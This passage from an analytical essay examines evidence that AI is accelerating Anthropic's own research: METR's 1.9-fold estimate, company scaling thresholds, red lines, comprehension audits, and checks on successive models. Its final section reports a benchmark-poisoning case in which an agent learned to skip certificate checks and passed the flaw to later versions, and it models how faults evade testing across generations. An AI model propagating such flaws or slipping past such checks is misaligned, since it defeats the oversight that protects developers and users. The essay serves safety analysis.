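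METR's access was limited, since its interviews had to avoid particularly sensitive topics and Anthropic withheld a few items altogether. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR worked from records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Anthropic dropped one planned check midway through the assessment, on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR hadn't reached a conclusion by then, so the assessment can't show whether safety work is getting a steady share.

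METR is funded by donations and took no payment, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR points out that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. That risk seems a more serious threat to its independence than one job offer.

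METR's access to unreleased models changed its result. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, then continued at its old rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR could also see three unreleased models, whose training runs ended between July and October. These models made a lasting increase in the rate of progress look more plausible than a single jump. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR got a higher figure because it included the unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

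### From benchmark scores to a 1.9-fold acceleration

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, which lets people compare models even after the best ones have more or less solved the older tests. METR compared how steeply Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025:

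$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{index points per year since October 2025}}{\text{index points per year before October 2025}}$$

The answer was 1.9, so in the past year Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed move the estimate from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Drawing also on the redacted evidence, METR judges that the true figure is around two but could be closer to 1.3 or 3. Its team disagreed, and "around two" is the view of most of the people who worked on the project.

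Analysts also have to decide how to treat release dates, because a developer that releases models more often can look as if it is progressing faster. To test for acceleration, Epoch AI prepares the data in four ways and fits eight curves to each. One of the four corrects for release frequency by drawing a sloping line between successive record-setting models. Epoch's main conclusions held in all four.

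Slow early growth would also inflate METR's ratio, because the earlier rate is the denominator. METR thinks Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If a normal rate for those years would have been a third higher, the same recent progress would be a 1.4-fold acceleration. METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. It suggests two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Only the first would suggest that the acceleration was smaller than it seemed.

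A more basic objection is that AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks, because it needs a clear signal of success. Later in November, METR published results on a wider range of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's "time horizon" measure, which rates a model by how long people need for the tasks it can complete. The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring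 philosophical arguments.

Designing good evaluations is central to safety research, and Leike's plan requires automated researchers that can do such work. The failure is a good reason not to read the 1.9 estimate as a doubling of Anthropic's general research ability, but it doesn't refute the estimate, which METR limited to "well-specified tasks".

The estimate could also be too low. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, and says that AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

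### How much of it comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration.

That 80% is a share of the increase in speed, so AI's contribution depends on how large the increase is. If Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, the increase is one extra year of progress, and AI supplies 0.8 of it. If the acceleration is 1.3, AI supplies only 0.24 of an extra year, and if it is 3, AI supplies 1.6 extra years. METR wouldn't be surprised by either acceleration, but AI's contribution is almost seven times as large at the higher one. Anthropic's researchers were also using AI before October 2025, so the calculation leaves out the help they were already getting.

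The interviews show why the causes are hard to separate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the causes. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

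Ruling out training compute also leaves out inference compute, the computing power Anthropic uses to run models after training. A company can get more research from the same model by running more copies of it for longer. METR's accounting would presumably count this as acceleration "due to AI". But whether the speedup comes from better models or more spending on inference matters for recursion, because a better model can help build a still better one, while someone has to keep paying for the extra inference. METR saw figures for Anthropic's spending on agents, but its public conclusions don't separate these two sources of speedup.

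Before its assessment, METR would have been surprised by a marked acceleration, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on computing power. To speed up that much, a company would need a remarkable increase in some other input. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz himself was surprised that so many people were surprised. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it says it isn't confident in this finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell how finely balanced the judgment was. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year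 away. That extrapolation assumes no such bottleneck, and METR has less confidence in that finding than in any of its others.

### Staff surveys and code counts

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made them. The average in October was about 12 times, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the company by the same factor, since ten quick experiments can all fail or wait in a queue for computing power.

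Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a fourfold gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be equally happy to have its technical staff work without AI but do everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. The post's author thought a gain that large very unlikely.

METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic survey in May, when it reviewed an argument from the company's February risk report. The report had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research and development. METR found that the survey behind this argument provided little evidence, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and a framing that METR thought needed changing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still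 agreed with the conclusion because its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of automation supported it, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also criticised the argument for ignoring the possibility that AI would speed up research a lot before automating it completely, which is roughly what METR reported six months later.

Controlled experiments should measure the speedup better, but they are getting harder to run. In early 2025, METR had software developers work with and without AI tools, and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%). By February 2026, METR believed that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year before, but its new data were only very weak evidence of how much (METR, 2026). It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. It also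 couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once, which is how the people whose speed matters most here now do much of their work.

Another way to measure the speedup is to count code instead of timing tasks. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026). The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, since a model can easily write 200 lines where a person would have written 50. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

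### The companies' own indices

In September, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the August share at 26%, up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will be leading its research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

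That extrapolation holds only if the last quarter of the work is about as easy to automate as the first, and METR's results on judgment give reason to doubt that it is. The measurement is also partly circular, because Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work. If Claude gives too much credit to its own work, newer versions could raise the index just by grading more generously.

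Some of Anthropic's other measures don't depend on such ratings. In one recurring test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from roughly three times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April. Timing the code can verify this result, but the test covers only one well-specified task, and Anthropic reported the figures itself, without an audit, just after filing to go public.

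OpenAI has measured its progress against a milestone, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. In *Research acceleration*, published in September, it said that it had reached this goal. People still direct the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to intervene.

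In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do, because real work is messier than test tasks and AI manages much shorter stretches of it. He finds that between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. He thinks the gap is widening.

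Naam is probably right that forecasts of AI systems doing years of work alone rest too heavily on clean test tasks. His data do less to undermine METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, because models that can't finish a long project alone may still let researchers run many more experiments. The data also cover only four months at one company, and staff who come to trust their agents may give them harder work, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because, he says, the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. So the strongest evidence for acceleration and the strongest evidence against it come from different companies, and nobody outside the companies can run both tests on the same models.

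### When improvement would sustain itself

A company could double its pace of AI development once and then stay at that pace. For development to keep accelerating by itself, each improvement has to contribute enough to the next one.

Suppose better AI gives a company one unit of extra progress, and the improved models then speed up research enough to yield a further gain of $r$ units. That gain yields $r^2$ more, and so on:

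$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r} \qquad (0 \le r < 1)$$

The total is twice the first gain if $r$ is 0.5 and five times the first gain if $r$ is 0.8. If $r$ is 1, every round adds as much as the one before, and if $r$ is above 1, every round adds more. In both cases, the total has no limit in the model. The term "criticality" comes from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction sustains itself once each fission sets off, on average, at least one more.

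| $r$ | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 | No ceiling |

After three rounds, a process that will eventually fade ($r = 0.9$) and one that will not ($r = 1.1$) differ in total progress by only about a fifth, well within the uncertainty of METR's estimate. A company could therefore be past the critical point for several generations of models before its total progress revealed this.

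METR estimated how much faster Anthropic is moving now, while $r$ describes how much the speed would respond to a further improvement in the models. METR's doubling therefore doesn't imply that $r = 0.5$, although that value also gives a total of two. To estimate $r$, a researcher would need the speedup at several levels of capability, with spending and headcount held constant. Anthropic reported a speedup of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 in September and later one of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and METR then estimated 1.9. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came at least partly from adding unreleased models to the data, so these figures don't reliably show how speed responds to capability.

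An equation that growth economists use for research in general shows what $r$ depends on. Let $A$ be the quality of a company's AI and $E$ its research effort. Then the proportional growth of $A$ is

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = k\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and $\beta$ is larger the faster good ideas become hard to find. Now let AI supply part of the effort, so that with a fixed human staff $E$ grows in proportion to $A^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of automated work in research as a whole. Growth then varies with $A^{\alpha\lambda-\beta}$, and it speeds up by itself only if $\alpha\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. In the terms of the simpler model,

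$$r = \frac{\alpha\lambda}{\beta}$$

If $\lambda/\beta$ were 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration, and automated work had a weight $\alpha$ of 0.5, $r$ would be 0.75 and the total gain would be four times the initial gain. At a weight of 0.6, the total would be ten times the initial gain, and at 0.7, $r$ would exceed 1. A fairly small increase in automation could therefore matter a great deal if research was already close to the critical point. The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure $\alpha$, because a company could automate nearly all its coding and still have a low $\alpha$ if progress mostly depends on choosing good experiments.

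Both versions treat $r$ as constant, although it could fall as easy improvements run out or rise as AI takes on more kinds of research. The equation also lets AI labour make up for any other scarce resource, but in practice a thousand highly capable agents may be waiting for the same computing cluster. The simple model also leaves out how long each round takes. A process with $r = 1.1$ and yearly rounds would be slower for a long while than one with $r = 0.8$ and monthly rounds. The 14-day wait that Amodei announced makes each round longer without changing what the round produces.

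A value of $r$ below the critical point can still be unsafe. If the fivefold gain at $r = 0.8$ arrived within a year or two, the people who check the models might not be able to keep up.

### Problems of method and problems of access

The redactions caused the loudest complaints about METR's assessment. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended them in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

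The trade-off is real, and the argument for withholding information is strongest for algorithmic methods, which a rival could copy. It is weaker for summary figures, such as how confident Anthropic is in its estimate. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Knowing that Anthropic was unsure would hardly have helped a rival build a better model. The difference between the public and private versions mattered to outsiders because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already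 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace, including where it stands against its policy. But a company's account of itself can't replace an outside check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had noted in May that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

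More access would settle some of the disputed points quickly, because the numbers already exist. With the unredacted report, other researchers could test whether the acceleration still appears with different choices of model and baseline. They could also see what METR knew about bottlenecks, and whether spending on agents had risen as fast as the research output.

METR and Anthropic's own researchers have both seen the redacted evidence, and both remain very uncertain about how to combine it to estimate the share of the acceleration due to AI or the value of $r$. Publishing it might bring in better ideas, but the people with the fullest access still don't have a method that gives a clear answer. They also don't have one for research judgment, which METR has only begun to test.

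For better measures, a company could record how long it takes to get from an idea to a finished experiment, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems chose, and how much capability it gains per unit of training compute. To find out whether human review is keeping up, it could plant errors in AI-written changes and count how many the reviewers catch. The most direct test of how much of any speedup is due to AI would be a trial in which randomly chosen research teams work for a few months with last year's model while the rest use the newest. The trial would be expensive, and teams share code and ideas, so the comparison wouldn't be clean. It would still be much better evidence than an emoji poll, but only the company can run it.

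## Setting a limit on automated AI research

A measurement like METR's changes what a company does only if someone has decided which result calls for action. Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold for automated research, and on 10 November 2026 the company told prospective shareholders that it had met it. Anthropic based that judgment on what it expected of future models, and the policy did not automatically require it to stop work.

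### What a threshold has to specify

A road speed limit has four parts: a quantity (speed), a level (say, 50 km/h), someone who judges whether a driver has broken it (a police officer or a court), and a penalty (a fine). Drivers don't set the limit, judge the case or choose the penalty, whereas a company developing AI usually sets its own limits, judges its own compliance and decides what happens if it breaks them.

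Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has two tests for automated AI research, and meeting either one is enough. The replacement test is met if Anthropic's models can do the work of all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The pace test requires "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it ever sustained without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

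"Double" has a particular meaning here, because AI progress multiplies. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, which together make a ninefold "effective scaleup". A company that moves twice as fast fits two such years into one, so it gets 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. If a normal year multiplies effective scale by $m$ and the acceleration is $a$, a year of accelerated progress gives

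$$m^{a}$$

With $m = 9$, METR's estimate of 1.9 would give about 65 times, and the ends of its plausible range, 1.3 and 3, would give about 17 and 729 times. METR measured benchmark scores, which don't convert neatly into effective scale, but the example shows that the gap between 1.9 and 2 matters little compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans. At the threshold, the company plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI-development activity, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and publish risk reports that at least one outside party reviews. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap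 Updates*, on 6 October it completed one of its planned safeguards, an automated method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. Its goal was to make the method at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounties combined.

Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't bypass, but it won't commit to adopting them on its own. Its promises to delay development depend on its rivals. For example, if it had a clear lead, it would delay until it could make a strong case that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it was significantly ahead.

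OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set a "High" level at models that help its researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Its "Critical" level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's leadership decides, with advice from an internal safety group. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set one level at AI that has made progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the company decides what counts as "substantially". It set another at AI that could fully automate the work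 of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

A company moving at the speed METR estimated would be close to Anthropic's threshold and far from OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which is harder to reach but carries the stronger consequence. If OpenAI relied on the speed test alone, it would also find out late that it had crossed its threshold. By the time it could confirm that progress had stayed at five times the 2024 pace for three months, it would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace.

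### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author, compares three versions of Anthropic's share prospectus, which show how the company's judgment changed. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened to it before, and that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", the prospectus's paraphrase of the pace test. On 10 November, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", and it removed a sentence saying that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

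Anthropic's statements about individual models were more cautious. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more in September's system card (the document on a model's abilities and risks) for Opus 5.5, which did not rule out a doubling. In the card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, one day before the determination, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also said that full replacement of its researchers did not seem close.

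METR's staff had also considered whether Anthropic had crossed the line by an earlier date, 15 July. They thought it plausible, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' new assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the line already. These judgments concern different dates, so they don't contradict each other.

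The rest of the dispute is partly about evidence and partly about what the policy means.

| Question | Data or wording? | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | Data | METR's range is wide enough to include hardly any acceleration and a tripling |
| How much of the speedup comes from AI? | Mostly data | Staff disagree about the causes, though the policy asks only for a "plausible" link |
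| Faster than what? | Both | The policy compares with progress made without much help from AI; METR compared with March 2024 to October 2025, when researchers were already using it |
| Do forecasts count? | Wording | Anthropic may "observe or expect" a doubling |
| Does a model cross the line, or the company's rate of progress? | Wording | The system card judged one model; the prospectus judged a trend |
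| How sure must Anthropic be? | Wording | The policy gives no probability |

It makes sense for forecasts to count. A benchmark shows faster progress only after researchers have done the work that produced the model, so a limit based on observed results will always take effect late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and it redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Publishing those forecasts would resolve more of the uncertainty than running another round of benchmarks.

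The confusion between a model and a rate of progress could have practical effects. Some of Anthropic's obligations, including the promise to hold back while it is in the lead, apply only to "highly capable" models. The policy defines these as models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic said that its rate of progress had crossed the threshold but its newest released model had not. On a strict reading, the company could be past its own threshold without yet having a model that triggers those obligations.

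### Concrete limits and meaningful ones

Researchers had predicted this kind of trouble. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were in academia, and five were elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The team invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, so the group probably leans towards people who already took the subject seriously.

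Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 20 of the 25 saw the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) counts only 14 who rated it a serious or primary risk, based on a chart in Field and colleagues' paper. Field and colleagues used Claude to help sort the answers for their charts, and a different way of sorting could easily put a few people in other categories. Both counts are majorities, but neither is a reliable estimate of what AI researchers in general think.

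The interviewees disagreed about whether to set "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. Their main concern was that a line precise enough to enforce might no longer correspond to the danger. One forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A benchmark score is concrete, but a model can reach it without being dangerous. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger more closely, but inspectors would have trouble recognising it, since even a tool that makes code run more efficiently uses software to improve software.

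They also worried about verification and timing. One researcher at a leading company called checking compliance "a nightmare", and others feared that enforcement would require intolerable surveillance. A red line could block useful work if it were set too early and would be useless if it were set too late. A former company researcher, however, called red lines the "dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule leaves little room for argument. Almost all the interviewees favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research. Governments would learn more from such reports, but they would still have to decide when to act on them.

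Anthropic's revisions to its own policy support the doubt that a limit can be defined precisely. In October 2024, it stopped specifying tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. It also added its first threshold for AI research. In March 2025, it split that threshold in two, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up AI development. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then revised the research threshold again in April and July. In the July notes, it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

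The July revision dealt with a gap. Suppose research is getting so much harder that the rate of progress would halve without AI, and AI tools restore it. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. That is reasonable for a limit on speed, but the researchers in this example might understand much less of their own work than they used to, and a test of pace would not detect that.

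### Human understanding as the limit

Anthropic seems to share that concern. In its early November prospectus, it said that even if Claude became technically able to design and build successive frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding, it did not expect to be able to use Claude this way safely. It was also considering policy changes to keep people in charge of frontier development, Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports. In a later post, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full, Amodei repeated the statement and denied that he wanted AI to govern people.

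The statement is the clearest public objection to full recursion by a company that might achieve it, but it isn't yet a limit. Anthropic predicted that the practice would be unsafe but did not promise to avoid it. It also didn't define "meaningful". If an engineer reads only summaries and approves a thousand AI-written changes a day, the company could say that a person supervised the work.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this with a "comprehension audit". Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it, who have to answer without AI. The auditors expect them to thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but not to explain why the model behaves as it does, which nobody in the field could do. If the team fails, it has to stop developing that work until it can explain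 it. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

The paper notes that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much work AI does and how often people step in, but don't set a value that would trigger action. A comprehension audit includes a trigger and measures something close to what people fear losing. However, someone has to choose the pass marks, and the audit could slow a company considerably. It also wouldn't catch every danger. Each team could understand its own part while nobody understood how the parts worked together, or while the whole process moved too fast for anyone outside to respond.

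### Ball's case for limiting only strong recursion

Dean Ball would limit strong recursion, where AI plans and builds its successor on its own, but would not ban weak recursion, where AI contributes to work that people direct. In Hyperdimensional, he accepts that weak recursion could sharply speed up AI development within a year or so and make the best systems more dangerous in fields such as biology and code-breaking. But he thinks the same abilities bring benefits that a ban would also block. Better chemical design could produce new materials as well as weapons, and the holes an AI system finds in software are ones that attackers could already use.

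Ball's strongest argument is that safety work relies on AI. Alignment research can also make models more capable, so a ban on using AI to improve AI would be hard to write without also banning some of that research. He compares the fear of recursion to the climate movement, which in his view began by opposing carbon emissions and grew hostile to energy use in general. He still supports some oversight of weak recursion at the largest companies, through embedded evaluators, public reports of loss-of-control incidents, strong cybersecurity and audits.

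METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report also applies to a limit of this kind, because AI can speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Safety tests and laws take time, and they can fall behind even while people still direct the research. Anthropic's two tests separate acceleration from full automation fairly well. The replacement test is close to strong recursion, and Anthropic says it is nowhere near meeting it. The pace test can catch weak recursion, and the company says it has met that test. A law aimed only at strong recursion would not have covered this acceleration.

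Ball could answer that disclosure and audits are the right response to rapid weak recursion. They would help, but they don't slow the recursion down, and an auditor who finds that a company is moving too fast needs a rule to cite. A rule could limit the pace without banning the practice. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, for example, starts once the company has trained a new frontier model, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Anthropic's researchers can still use older models during the wait. Ball's argument is convincing against a ban on weak recursion, but much less so against a speed limit.

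The waiting period is also more concrete than the pace test, since anyone with access to the company's logs could check it. But it has the weakness that Field and colleagues' interviewees described, because 14 days is not tied to any particular level of danger.

### Who may write the limit, and who may rewrite it

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors. The trust can demand an outside review of a risk report and approves the reviewers, but the policy gives it no veto over a change to the threshold. The company doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as leaving the founders largely in charge through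 a special class of share, and as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. On his reading, the company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop of recursive self-improvement. The people who can change the limit therefore have strong commercial reasons to loosen it.

Anthropic could always revise its policy, including key commitments, and the policy said so, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by Holden Karnofsky, who works there. He concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. In 2023, for example, the company promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, it had not done so in the detail it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to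 a later revision, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company later said that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level, but the early-warning tests it had also promised were missing.

The 2026 policy relies less on fixed safeguards and more on "strong arguments" for safety. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi) that Anthropic also decides which arguments are good.

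None of this proves that Anthropic revised its threshold in bad faith. The timing looks awkward, because Anthropic changed the definition on 8 July, a week before the date on which METR thinks it may already have crossed the threshold. But the new definition fixed a real flaw, and four months later Anthropic declared that it had met the revised threshold. A company that had changed the definition to avoid meeting it would be unlikely to do that. A threshold that nobody could revise would be worse, because the first definitions were poor.

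It would be safer to separate the people who propose a revision from the people who approve it. Engineers at the company know best where a definition fails, but an outside body could decide whether the new wording improves the definition or just helps the company avoid the limit. That body could also require the company to publish its result under the old definition before adopting a new one. Anthropic accepts part of this, writing in its policy that third parties should probably decide which developers have to prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are good enough. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that company frameworks have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A definition that one company drafts for itself may therefore shape the rules for everyone.

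## Checking a new AI system before it helps build the next

A company can obey every speed limit on AI development and still build a system it shouldn't trust with research, so each new system needs its own check before it starts work on the next. The best evidence that engineering can help comes from this task. In 2026, AI agents reduced ten well-known kinds of bad behaviour in other models, and their best methods scored higher than the methods researchers had proposed, where there were any. It is less clear what happens if a check misses a fault and the faulty system then helps build and test its successor.

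### How faults carry over

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example of an AI system passing a flaw on to later versions. In an experimental system called Hyperagents, one AI agent rewrites both a second agent and its own procedure for making improvements. Roesner and Kohno poisoned the system's benchmark with tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which programs normally reject. The agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

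Even a small chance of such a fault adds up over many generations. If each generation keeps the intended aims with probability $p$, independently of the others, a chain of $n$ generations keeps them throughout with probability $p^n$. For twenty generations, that probability is about 67% if $p$ is 0.98, and only about 36% if $p$ is 0.95.

This calculation assumes that nobody corrects anything. Suppose instead that developers test each generation, that the test catches a share $c$ of the failures, and that developers repair whatever it catches. The probability becomes

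$$\left[1-(1-p)(1-c)\right]^{n}$$

A test that catches 80% of failures raises the 36% to 82%. Three such tests would raise it to 99% if their misses were independent, because fewer than one failure in a hundred would get past all three. If they all miss the same failures, the extra two tests add nothing.

| Assumption | Chains of 20 that keep their aims, $p = 0.98$ | The same, $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
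| No correction | 67% | 36% |
| One test that catches 80% of failures | 92% | 82% |
| Three such tests with independent misses | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| Three such tests that miss the same failures | 92% | 82% |
| No correction, but one shared cause decides the whole chain | 98% | 95% |

The last row shows that correlated errors can also help. If every generation uses the same training method, and the method works either for all of them or for none, 95% of chains keep their aims instead of 36%. The other 5% are wrong from the first generation onwards, so developers in this situation should put most of their effort into checking the first system.

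Developers can also correct a fault in a later generation. If they have a 50% chance of restoring lost aims in the next generation, and $p$ is 0.95, about 91% of the generations in a long chain have the intended aims. But only 36% of twenty-generation chains keep those aims throughout. A late repair is useful only if the faulty generation has done no irreversible damage and hasn't weakened the tests its successor will face.

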